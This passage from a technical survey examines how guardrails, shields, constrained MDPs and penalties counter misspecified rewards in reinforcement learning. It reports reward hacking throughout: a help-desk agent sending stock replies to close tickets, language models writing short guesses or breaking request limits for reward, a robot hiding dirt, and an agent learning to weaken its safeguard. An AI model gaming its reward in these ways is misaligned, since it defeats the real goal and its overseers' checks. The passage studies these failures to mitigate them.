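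The theorem is reassuring when the reward is correct, because training with a well-chosen guardrail still leads to an optimal policy. But the proof works for any reward, including a wrong one. If the policy that earns the most proxy reward never violates the safety condition, it remains optimal for the proxy with the guardrail in place. The guardrail may prevent accidents during training, but training still leads to the same bad policy.

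At the help desk, the policy that closes the most tickets sends only stock replies. The table shows three possible safety conditions, assuming that each action always has its average result, that the fallback policy resolves every ticket, and that the penalty for triggering the fallback policy is large.

| The fallback policy takes over when | Effect of sending only stock replies | What the agent learns to do | Value per minute |
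|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 tickets are waiting | Keeps the queue as short as possible | Send only stock replies | 0.20 |
| Customers reopened more than 60 tickets in the past hour | 48 reopened, no violation | Send only stock replies | 0.20 |
| Customers reopened more than 30 tickets in the past hour | 48 reopened, violation | Resolve half the time, send stock replies half the time | 0.60 |

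Queue length worked well for the load balancer, but it is useless here because stock replies clear the queue faster than anything else the agent could do. Limiting reopened tickets works better, but only if the limit is low enough to rule out the policy that scores highest on the proxy. Even then, the agent sends as many stock replies as the limit allows.

A designer can use the theorem to test a safety condition against both rewards. The best policy for the true objective should never violate the condition, or the guardrail would rule that policy out, and the best policy for the proxy should violate it, or the guardrail would have no lasting effect. The limit of 30 passes both tests, since an agent that resolves every ticket has only 12 reopened in an hour. The second test is easier to carry out, because the designers can train an agent on the proxy in a simulation without a guardrail and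 see whether it violates the condition.

### What the agent learns while something else is in control

A fallback policy also affects which situations the agent can learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* gives an example from video streaming, where the agent chooses the picture quality of each piece of video. If the viewer's buffer of downloaded video runs out, playback stops. An untrained agent without a safeguard could cause pauses as long as the video, so a simple rule takes over whenever the buffer is low. Because the agent never acts when the buffer is low, it never learns what to do in that situation.

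The researchers solved this by showing the agent a false, lower buffer level and calculating what would have happened from there. They also gradually lowered the takeover threshold until the agent had full control. The agent avoided the long pauses early in training and performed as well at the end as one without the safeguard. The method depends on the buffer being simple enough to calculate. A company couldn't calculate how its customers would have reacted to a reply that the guardrail blocked.

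Abrupt switching also makes it harder for the agent to learn. When the fallback policy takes over, what happens next no longer depends on the action the agent proposed, so the agent learns little about which of its proposals were better. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* with a pole balanced on a moving cart. The fallback policy always steered the cart towards the centre of the track, while the agent's target was either the centre or a point 10 or 20 centimetres away. When the two targets differed, the number of interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the agent stopped improving.

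A wrong reward will normally conflict with the safety condition, so we should expect the agent to keep triggering the fallback policy, or to learn very slowly how to avoid triggering it.

Cao and colleagues propose to blend the two policies instead of switching between them:

action = (1 − λ) · agent's action + λ · fallback action

The fallback policy's weight λ rises smoothly from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. On four simulated control tasks, the blended policy never violated the safety limits. In flying a small four-rotor drone to a target, it earned an average return of 741, while an agent that switched abruptly between policies earned 17.5 and violated the limits 50 times. However, abrupt switching earned slightly more on a blood glucose regulation task. Blending also requires actions that can be averaged, such as forces or doses.

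The agent also learns how late λ should rise. When its task conflicted more with the fallback policy, it learned to give that policy less weight until it was close to the boundary. This is a sensible way to avoid an overcautious rule if the reward is correct, but an agent with a wrong reward would be learning to weaken its own safeguard. The fallback policy would still have full control at the boundary.

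### Shields computed in advance

The designers chose the limit of 100 requests by judgement. In some systems, designers can calculate exactly when to intervene. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The shield is a program that blocks an action only if the action could make a violation unavoidable.

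One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent's task is to save energy, but it isn't told how energy use depends on the water level.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank if nothing flows out. When the water gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these limits, the shield doesn't restrict the agent.

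The program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It first marks the states that violate the specification as dangerous. It then adds every state from which the environment could force the system into a dangerous state whatever the agent did, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The shield allows only actions that keep the system out of the marked states. The marked states resemble the doomed states in the theorem about the load balancer, but the program works them out before the agent starts.

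A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. With replacement, the designers have to decide what reward to assign to the blocked action. They can punish the agent or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, the agent may go on proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since it loses nothing by doing so. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield blocks those actions anyway, but the shield then has to stay on after training. They say it also has to stay on if the agent is punished, because punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions.

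Absolute safety is often impossible. A delivery drone can't rule out every collision if other aircraft behave erratically. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by researchers who helped to develop the method, describes shields that block an action if, even with the safest possible behavior afterward, the chance of a violation within a set number of steps would exceed a threshold. In a demonstration with a simulated drone in gusty wind, shields with thresholds of 3 and 5 percent led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or a shield that allowed no risk, which made the drone fly all the way around a building.

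Because the shield checks the risk of each step separately, an agent can stay within these thresholds at every step and still end up with a total risk well above them.

Shields are useful for our problem mainly because their specification is independent of the reward. If the model is right, an absolute guarantee holds however badly the designers chose the reward. Penalizing harm through the reward is less reliable. In an experiment from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent gained a point for reaching a goal and lost one for slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, whereas with a shield it rarely slipped.

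The drawback is that someone has to supply a correct model and express the harm as something that must never happen. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield doesn't protect against it. Recent work reduces the need to supply a model in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from the agent's own experience and regularly recomputes the shield, while *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside the agent and uses it to estimate which states are safe. Such shields can make mistakes early on, when they have little data.

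The second burden is harder to reduce. A shield could guarantee that the help-desk agent never closes a ticket without sending a reply. But nobody knows how to write a formal specification of a reply that solves the customer's problem, and if they did, they could use that specification as the reward.

In some control problems, the goal is easy to specify, and the fallback policy can guarantee that the system reaches it as well as avoiding harm. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) considers tasks where a system must reach a target region and stay there, such as keeping a pendulum upright. The method assumes that a controller is already known to do this, though perhaps slowly or wastefully. At each step, a program chooses between that controller and a trained agent, based on the agent's estimate of its future reward. The paper proves that, under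 its assumptions, the combination still reaches the target, and this guarantee comes entirely from the fallback policy.

### Guardrails in an operating system

Engineers rarely have a complete model of a large software system, so they monitor the running system instead. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general framework for operating systems that let trained models make decisions, such as how to allocate memory or which task to run next. A developer states a property that should hold, when to check it, and what to do if it fails. The framework is meant to turn this into a small monitor that runs inside the core of the operating system.

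They list six kinds of property. The table's last column, which is not part of their framework, addresses whether a check of each kind could expose a model trained on the wrong reward.

| Property | Example | Could it expose a wrong reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | The values stay within the range seen in training | No, a model can exploit its reward on familiar inputs |
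| Similar inputs give similar decisions | Small measurement errors don't change how fast data is sent | No, a bad policy can be perfectly steady |
| Outputs are legal | The model doesn't allocate more memory than there is | Only if the exploit breaks a fixed rule |
| Decisions are good enough | A model that manages a cache does better than random choice | Yes, if the measure of quality differs from the reward |
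| The model is worth its cost | Running it takes less time than it saves | Only if the time saved is measured separately from the reward |
| The system is fair and no task gets stuck | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds | Yes, if the harm takes this form |

The monitor can respond to a violation in four ways. It can record the violation, replace the model with a known-safe rule (the fallback policy), retrain the model on newer data, or free up resources by stopping other tasks or lowering their priority. Retraining makes sense when conditions have changed, but not when the reward is wrong.

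Saxena and colleagues demonstrate the framework on LinnOS, a system that predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly, so that it can send the request to another copy of the data. LinnOS is trained to make predictions rather than to maximise a reward, but the guardrail works in the same way. Once a second, the monitor checks how often the model has sent requests to a slow drive because it wrongly predicted a fast response. If the rate of these mistakes is above 5 percent, the monitor turns the model off and the system returns to its default behaviour. In the test, the average delay after this happened was lower than with LinnOS running without a guardrail. This is a single demonstration, but the measure is well chosen because the mistakes directly cause delays.

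They suggest that, to save developers work, the framework could take a guardrail's performance measure from the model's reward function. This would be a mistake if the reward might be wrong, because the guardrail would miss the same failures as the reward. At the help desk, the guardrail would count closed tickets, so an agent that sent only stock replies would pass with the highest possible score.

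Saxena and colleagues also warn that several guardrails can interfere with one another. For example, a monitor that lowers a task's priority to reduce delays elsewhere could make that task wait too long, which would trigger the fairness check. The system might then alternate between the two violations.

### Distance in place of collisions

Some harms, such as a self-driving car's collisions, are too rare to monitor directly, and a guardrail that reacts to a collision comes too late to prevent it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) therefore uses a correlated measure, the distance to nearby vehicles. Cars come too close far more often than they collide, so distance gives a warning while there is still time to act.

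The guardrail starts each drive with a budget for the total cost of driving too close. At every step, it divides what is left of the budget by the number of steps remaining:

limit for this step = remaining budget / remaining steps

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first limit is 0.1. If the car uses half the budget in the first 20 steps, the limit falls to 5/80, or about 0.06. The guardrail lowers the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the agent proposes an action that would exceed the limit, the guardrail replaces it with the available action with the lowest predicted risk. Unlike a limit on average cost during training, this rules out a short burst of very dangerous driving.

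Tomashevskiy tested the guardrail in four simulated settings (merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack), each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, a reduction of 91.6 percent. But in the merging setting with the most changeable traffic, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198, a difference well within the variation between runs.

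The guardrail greatly reduced the measured risk from driving too close, but it also reduced the minimum distance to other vehicles or to the edge of the road in 15 of the 16 combinations of setting and traffic. Tomashevskiy takes this to mean that the guardrail intervenes selectively and doesn't always force the car to keep a large gap. That is plausible, since a small gap can be safe when both cars are moving at the same speed. But anyone who had monitored only the minimum distance would have concluded that the guardrail made driving more dangerous. The exact definition of a correlated measure therefore matters a great deal, because two measures of the same idea can move in opposite directions.

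The agent in these tests finished training before the guardrail was added, so it could not learn to get around the distance limit. The tests therefore fairly measure how well the guardrail filters a fixed policy, but they provide little evidence about an agent that keeps training with the guardrail in place.

The formal guarantee also assumes that some action within the limit is always available. Mao and colleagues gave self-driving vehicles as an example of a system with no fallback policy that is guaranteed to be safe. A load balancer can always stop making copies and let the queues drain, but a car that is already too close to the one in front may have no safe action left.

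## Can limits on correlated measures be built into training?

A fallback policy has to keep overriding an agent whose reward is wrong. Designers can instead build the limit into training, which then searches for the policy with the highest proxy return among those that respect the limit. If the search succeeds, the agent doesn't need a fallback policy while it runs.

### Constrained MDPs

The standard form of such a problem is the constrained MDP, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. After each action, the environment produces a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost within a limit d:

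maximise J(π, proxy) subject to J(π, cost) ≤ d

The second J is an ordinary return, computed from costs instead of rewards. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, and reversing the inequality turns an upper limit into a lower limit.

Suppose the help desk treats reopened tickets as the cost. Because the help desk has only one state, we can give the limit as an average per minute. With a discount factor of 0.9, a limit of d per minute is equivalent to a limit of 10d on the discounted total. The table shows the policy that closes the most tickets under each of four limits.

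| Limit on reopened tickets per minute | Best policy for the proxy | Tickets closed per minute | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Send only stock replies | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | Resolve 75% of the time, send stock replies 25% | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | Resolve every ticket | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | Resolve half the time, wait half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A limit of 0.8 excludes nothing, and a limit of 0.35 restrains the agent only partly. At 0.2, the agent could send stock replies only if it spent part of its time waiting. It would then close fewer tickets, so it resolves every ticket instead. A limit of 0.1 is too strict, because even an agent that did only good work would exceed it.

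Setting the limit too low does more harm here than setting it too high. A limit 0.1 below the best level halves the value to customers, while one 0.1 above it lowers the value only from 1.00 to 0.87. A company unsure of the right limit should therefore choose a looser one in this case, although a tighter one could be better elsewhere.

The policy at 0.35 is a mixture. An ordinary MDP would not need one, because some policy that never randomises is always among the best. At the help desk, the highest proxy return always lies at a corner of the triangle of policies. The limit cuts off the stock-reply corner along a straight line, which creates a new corner partway along the edge between resolving and stock replies.

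### Learning the weight during training

Most training methods can only maximise a single number, so researchers usually fold the limit into the reward with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

L(π, λ) = J(π, proxy) − λ · (J(π, cost) − d)

The multiplier is a price on cost. Training changes it as well as the policy:

1. The agent trains for a while on the proxy reward minus λ times the cost.
2. The training program measures the average cost and compares it with d.
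3. If the cost is above the limit, the program raises λ. If the cost is below the limit, the program lowers λ, but never below zero.

The last step follows a simple rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (cost − d))

A penalty with a fixed weight is the special case where the step size is zero. At the help desk, a fixed penalty can't produce the mixture in the table, because it changes the objective but leaves the triangle's corners where they were. Resolving earns 1.0 − 0.2λ a minute and stock replies earn 1.5 − 0.8λ, and these are equal at λ ≈ 0.83. Below that weight the agent sends only stock replies, between 0.83 and 5 it resolves every ticket, and above 5 it only waits.

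Suppose the multiplier is learned, the limit is 0.35, the step size is 0.5, and the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in each round.

| Round | Multiplier | What the agent does | Reopened per minute | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, rising to 0.675 | Stock replies | 0.8 | +0.225 each round |
| 5 | 0.9 | Resolves | 0.2 | −0.075 |
| 6 | 0.825 | Stock replies | 0.8 | +0.225 |
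| 7 | 1.05 | Resolves | 0.2 | −0.075 |
| 8 | 0.975 | Resolves | 0.2 | −0.075 |
| 9 | 0.9 | Resolves | 0.2 | −0.075 |
| 10 | 0.825 | Stock replies | 0.8 | +0.225 |

From round 6 the pattern repeats every four rounds, with one round of stock replies and three of resolving. The average is the 25 to 75 mixture that solves the problem, but the agent doesn't follow that mixture in any single round. A company that stopped training at round 6 would deploy an agent that sends only stock replies.

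Real training changes the policy gradually, which softens the swings. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) also recommends updating the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, so that the agent has time to respond to each new value. But the multiplier can still overshoot and oscillate, as *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) notes. The rule above adds up past violations, so λ stays high for a while after the agent has begun to comply. A common remedy is to make λ also respond to the size of the current violation. For language models, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers another remedy, a variant of the method in which the last policy provably converges, not just the average.

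A limit that the agent cannot yet meet can also disrupt learning. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) treats success at a robot's task as a minimum requirement, which an untrained robot fails to meet. The multiplier therefore grows from the start, and large swings in it can make learning unstable. In an experiment from *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the multiplier on an unmet limit kept growing until the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. Rescaling the multipliers prevented this. However, when all the behavioural limits applied at once, the agent learned to obey them but failed entirely at its main task.

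### Why a limit is easier to state than a weight

At the help desk, any fixed penalty with a weight between 0.83 and 5 gives customers the best possible service. But the company couldn't know this range, which depends on the rewards for each action.

Suppose a software update lets the agent close 2.0 tickets a minute with stock replies instead of 1.5, with the same number reopened. The weight at which the agent changes its behavior rises from 0.83 to 1.67. If the company had chosen a weight of 1, its agent would switch from resolving every ticket to resolving none. A limit of 0.2 reopened tickets a minute would still work. This matters particularly when we distrust the reward, because the right weight depends on the size of that reward and the limit doesn't. The company could also base a sensible limit on how many tickets customers reopen when experienced staff handle them.

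*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for using limits rather than weights in machine learning generally. A weight has no meaning by itself because it compares quantities that may have different units, and a weight that works for one task or network may fail for another. Finding a good one takes trial and error, and every trial is a complete training run. In one example, at least half of a neural network's connections had to be removed. Finding a suitable weight took seven runs, whereas a method that adjusts the multiplier can meet the requirement in one.

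Sometimes no weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below some level. With any weight below 1, the solution to the penalised problem has sin(x) at its maximum, regardless of the limit, and with any weight above 1 it has sin(x) at zero and cos(x) at its maximum. The help desk's best policy also flips at a certain weight, but at exactly that weight, 0.83, the desired mixture is as good as any other policy. In the cosine example, no weight makes the desired point one of the best. The multiplier method found this point at every level Ramirez and colleagues tested, provided they damped the multiplier's swings.

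They also argue that limits improve accountability, because raising a limit visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a weight has the same effect but can look like routine tuning. They still favor a weight when the company would happily accept a few more reopened tickets in return for much faster service, because a weight better reflects that preference. They acknowledge that a model that meets a limit on its training data can still exceed it on new data.

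*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets a robot's reward to zero and states everything the robot should achieve as a constraint. Training then adjusts all the weights automatically, but the designers have to choose a threshold for each goal instead of a weight.

### Stopping each reward at its turning point

The help desk needs a cap on a correlated measure that restrains an agent with a wrong reward. Each of the four studies that follow tests something close to this, though none tests it exactly.

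The earliest study applies limits to the proxy rewards themselves. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One, called METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the intent matched, for example whether both lines were questions. They used an average of other measures of the text's quality and variety, instead of human ratings, as the true objective.

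When the researchers trained the model on either reward alone, the quality score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so the best stopping point for the pair differs from the two separate proxy points. To find it, they fitted a curved surface to the quality scores from all the runs, with the two rewards as the horizontal axes, and took its highest point.

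They then used these values as thresholds in a constrained MDP, in three versions:

- In the first, the model stays as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while each reward reaches *at least* its proxy point.
- In the second, it also stays close to the original, but each reward must *equal* its proxy point.
- In the third, it maximises the combined rewards while each stays *at or below* its proxy point.

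The first two gave better text than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the second was slightly ahead at the end. The third, the most literal cap, did not do as well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, which they say is common when a goal and its constraint conflict. A help desk that rewards closed tickets and caps reopened ones has a milder version of the same conflict.

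The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10 percent too low made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Setting them 10 percent too high led the model to optimise the rewards past the point where they were useful. Training for three times as long harmed the constrained model less than the one with fixed weights, as expected if the limits were working.

The main drawback is that finding the proxy points requires measuring the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs for this, and gave the fixed-weight methods ten runs to choose their weights. They also tried searching for the thresholds within a single run. The program tried a pair of thresholds, trained until the model reached them, checked the quality score, and moved towards pairs that scored better. This saved a lot of computation, but the search sometimes settled on a pair that was better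 than similar pairs but not the best overall. The researchers add that the range of possible thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single reward model built from a language model. It located the proxy point the same way, by training without constraints and comparing the reward with scores from a "gold" model. This approach doesn't help a company that can't measure the true objective at all, but such a company can always count reopened tickets.

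### When a second reward takes over

Developers often add a second measure to the reward so that the agent will do well on both. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that this can go badly. They trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for responses under 200 tokens (word fragments). The two aims are compatible because short correct solutions exist. In another setting, the second reward went to any negative final answer. Only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward imitates a flaw in a grader.

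The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts. The models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, have about 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | 4B, brevity rewarded | 4B, negative answers rewarded | 1.7B, negative answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 61.6% | 4.0% |
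| Learned multiplier | 22.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Second reward only if correct | 58.1% | 63.2% | 49.4% |

With equal weights and a reward for brevity, the larger model stopped working through problems and wrote only nine-token guesses. Reducing the second weight to 0.1 prevented failure in the larger model in one setting, but in neither model in the other two.

Small weights fail partly because of the training method, GRPO. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. The short responses get a reward of w, the weight on brevity, and the other six get 0. After the division, each short response scores 1.73 whether w is 0.5 or 0.001, so lowering the weight does not reduce the pressure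 toward brevity when every response is wrong.

The result for the learned multiplier, which Li and colleagues adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, is more worrying. Their version set a minimum, requiring at least half the responses to earn the second reward, whereas the help desk would set a maximum. Once half the responses did, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty of the 500 training steps, and the model then trained on correctness alone. The model never recovered, presumably because it wrote so few worked solutions by then that training had hardly any correct ones to reinforce.

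This suggests that removing a bad incentive may not undo what the agent has learned from it, so a limit that first takes effect late in training may not correct the behavior. It isn't evidence against caps, since a cap on short answers would have discouraged them as they became more common.

Li and colleagues propose giving the second reward only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct one 0.5, and a correct and short one 1, so brevity can't make up for a mistake. With this rule, the larger model's responses were 44 percent shorter than when only correctness was rewarded, but the share of problems it solved was about five percentage points lower.

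Someone has to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone and choose the reward that changes the model least, because they expect a loophole to pull a model towards very unusual behaviour. This method picked correctness every time, but it takes one extra training run per reward, and they concede that a reward can change the model very little and still be the wrong choice. A help desk could apply the rule by counting a closed ticket only if the customer doesn't reopen it, but it would have to wait before counting each ticket.

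### Penalising known ways to cheat

Two studies from late 2026 penalise a direct measure of the unwanted behaviour, using fixed weights. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) is the smaller one. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt, and it can carry each patch to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

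After 500 episodes of training on the sensor alone, the robot hid two patches and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward for each patch hidden and for finishing with dirt still in hand. Hiding a patch gains only 1 on the sensor, so it now lowered the total reward. After 800 episodes, the robot hid nothing and delivered two patches. Both robots scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor.

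Osei also proves that in this world

gain in sensor score = deliveries + cost

because the robot can hide a patch, deliver it, or pick it up without delivering it, and each possibility adds 1 to both sides. If a program stopped the robot after K units of cost, its deliveries could therefore never fall short of the sensor's gain by more than K. This would be a guarantee for every episode and not just on average. Osei did not train a robot under such a cap.

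The experiment is weaker evidence for the penalty than it first appears. Besides the penalty, the second robot had longer training and 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot slid back towards its old performance despite the penalty. The experiment also used only one layout. Osei describes the final policy as free of both forms of cheating, but it still had a cost of 1 with nothing hidden, so it must have picked up one patch and never delivered it. The figures also seem slightly inconsistent, since both robots started from the same layout and ended on the same sensor score, yet their gains are listed as 2 and 3.

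The exact formula requires the designer to have listed every way to cheat, and anyone who can do that can calculate the true reward by subtraction. Reopened tickets are a much rougher guide, because customers reopen some tickets even when the agent does everything right.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, uses more realistic tasks and a language model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one task, the agent completes jobs using an outside service, and its instructions limit the number of requests it may make. It can finish the task within this limit but gets a higher reward by exceeding it. Shen trained one version of the agent on the task reward alone and another with 1 subtracted from the reward if the agent broke a rule at any point in the task.

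| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule (tight allowance) | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished without breaking a rule (tight allowance) | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Useful work (tight allowance) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work (generous allowance) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalty improved both compliance and useful work compared with the original model. It reduced useful work slightly compared with training on the task reward alone when the allowance was generous. The reduction was much larger when the allowance was tight, but the agent trained on the task reward alone had often done its extra work by breaking the rule. Each figure comes from 48 attempts.

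The reward in this task was accurate, in that more requests did produce more work. Shen also tested an inaccurate reward, in a task where the agent repairs software and is rewarded based on a validation report. Training on that reward alone raised the reported score but reduced the amount of actual repair. An agent trained on the same kind of task with the penalty did 0.808 of the real work and broke no rules in 48 attempts. This is the closest result here to the case we care about, although the penalty still relied on a reliable record of every violation.

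A fixed weight suits these tasks because the limit is zero, so there is no mixture to find. In principle, any weight works if it exceeds the most an agent could gain by breaking a rule. For example, if the best honest result earns 0.7 and the best dishonest one earns 1.0, the weight must be above 0.3. But this condition applies only to the best possible policy, and the trained agent still broke rules in 8.3 percent of attempts.

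The habit of respecting limits carried over to some new situations. On 32 tasks where the rules about evidence changed partway through, the agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1 percent of attempts, compared with 53.1 percent for the agent trained on task reward alone. But when Shen introduced the penalty after the agent had already learned to break rules, it only partly corrected the behavior. Agents can easily learn to break rules. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the agent trained on task reward alone profited from a violation in 97.9 percent of its attempts at the outside-service task.

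### Breaking the limit in order to learn it

All of these methods teach an agent to respect a limit by letting it exceed the limit first. In the worked example, the multiplier doesn't move until customers have reopened too many tickets. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that a penalty has the same problem, since an agent must violate a constraint often enough for the bad results to influence its estimates. This does no harm in a simulation, but on a live system the company needs some other protection during training, such as a fallback policy.

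A constrained MDP also limits only the expected total, so a data centre could respect it and still overheat badly now and then. Dalal and colleagues therefore set a limit for every state, and add a final layer to the agent's policy that corrects each action before the agent takes it. The layer relies on a simple prediction of the measured quantity:

next value ≈ current value + g · action

A neural network learns g, the effect of the action in the current state, from earlier records. Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and each unit of the action raises the temperature by 0.5 degrees. If the agent proposes 4 units, the predicted temperature is 26 degrees, so the layer reduces the action to 2 units, the smallest change that keeps the prediction within the limit.

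In simulations where an object had to stay clear of boundaries, agents with this layer never violated a limit during training, and they learned faster than agents without it. But before this training, the researchers had to prepare the network by running 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, without the layer's protection. They ended an episode whenever those actions broke a limit.

Dalal and colleagues designed the method for physical systems, in which one or a few actions can correct the measured quantity. A customer may not reopen a ticket until days after the reply that caused the problem, when it is too late to correct that reply.

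## Does it help to limit how far the agent optimises?

A measure such as reopened tickets may arrive too late to help, and some systems have no useful second measure. Designers can then use the proxy alone and keep the policy close to behaviour under which the proxy tracks the true objective, either by stopping training early or by penalising the agent for departing from that behaviour.

### Stopping at a doubtful bend

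Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on the drop in proxy gain at each bend in the path of steepest ascent. The designers supply an angle θ and assume that the true reward lies within θ of the proxy, with both rewards projected onto the directions in which policies can move. Training stops before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the projected proxy

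The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (The pseudocode in their paper has this comparison the wrong way round.)

The stopping rule comes from geometry. For each unit of distance, a step at an angle φ to the proxy reward vector raises the proxy return by cos φ times the vector's length. If the true reward lies at an angle θ from the proxy, on the opposite side from the step, it makes an angle of φ + θ with the step. The step lowers the true return if that sum is more than 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ < sin θ. Training therefore continues only while the next step cannot lower the return under any reward within θ of the proxy.

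At the help desk, the projected proxy has a length of 1.08 and the real angle is 68 degrees, so the threshold is 1.00. At the bend, where waiting reaches zero, the gain drops from 1.08 to 0.35. This is below the threshold, so training stops there, with the value to customers at its peak of 0.52 a minute.

The company doesn't need to know the angle precisely here, because any θ between 19 and 90 degrees stops training at the same bend. But if it trusted its proxy too much and set θ to 15 degrees, the threshold would be 0.28, and training would continue until the agent sent only stock replies. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may do no better than unrestricted training when θ is too small. When θ is too large, the rule is still safe but stops training sooner than necessary.

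In Karwowski and colleagues' randomly generated worlds, the rule prevented every drop in true return, but it gave up on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule is pessimistic, since the next step after it stops would typically harm just one of the possible true rewards and improve most of the others. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding Goodharting is essential.

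They had generated both rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle. A designer would have to estimate it, for example from the amount of data behind a reward model or by paying experts to judge a sample of behaviour. The rule also requires the distance between successive occupancy measures, which takes a lot of computation to estimate in a large environment. They suggest, but barely explore, a less demanding use of the same idea, which is to collect more information about the true reward at the stopping point.

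### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues limit optimisation by adding a penalty to the objective for departing from the reference policy. The size of the penalty depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under that policy.

To derive it, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. We write μ for the new policy's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1, and μ_ref for the reference policy's.

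1. Split the rescaled proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder: proxy = r · true + E. Under the reference policy, E has a mean of zero, is uncorrelated with the true reward, and has a variance of 1 − r².
2. Average both sides over the new policy's behaviour and rearrange. This gives: true gain = (1/r) · (proxy gain − average of E). The gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations.
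3. Find the largest possible average of E. Since E averages zero under the reference policy, its average under the new policy is Σ (μ − μ_ref) · E. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum of products, and here it gives a maximum of √(1 − r²) · √χ².

The last quantity is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

Putting the steps together gives the bound:

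true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The bound prepares for an agent that moves straight towards the proxy's errors. Dropping the constants leaves an objective that designers can train on without seeing the true reward:

maximise J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

For the help desk, the reference policy chooses actions at random, so r is 0.37. The table applies the bound to the agent whose preference for actions with a high proxy reward grows with β.

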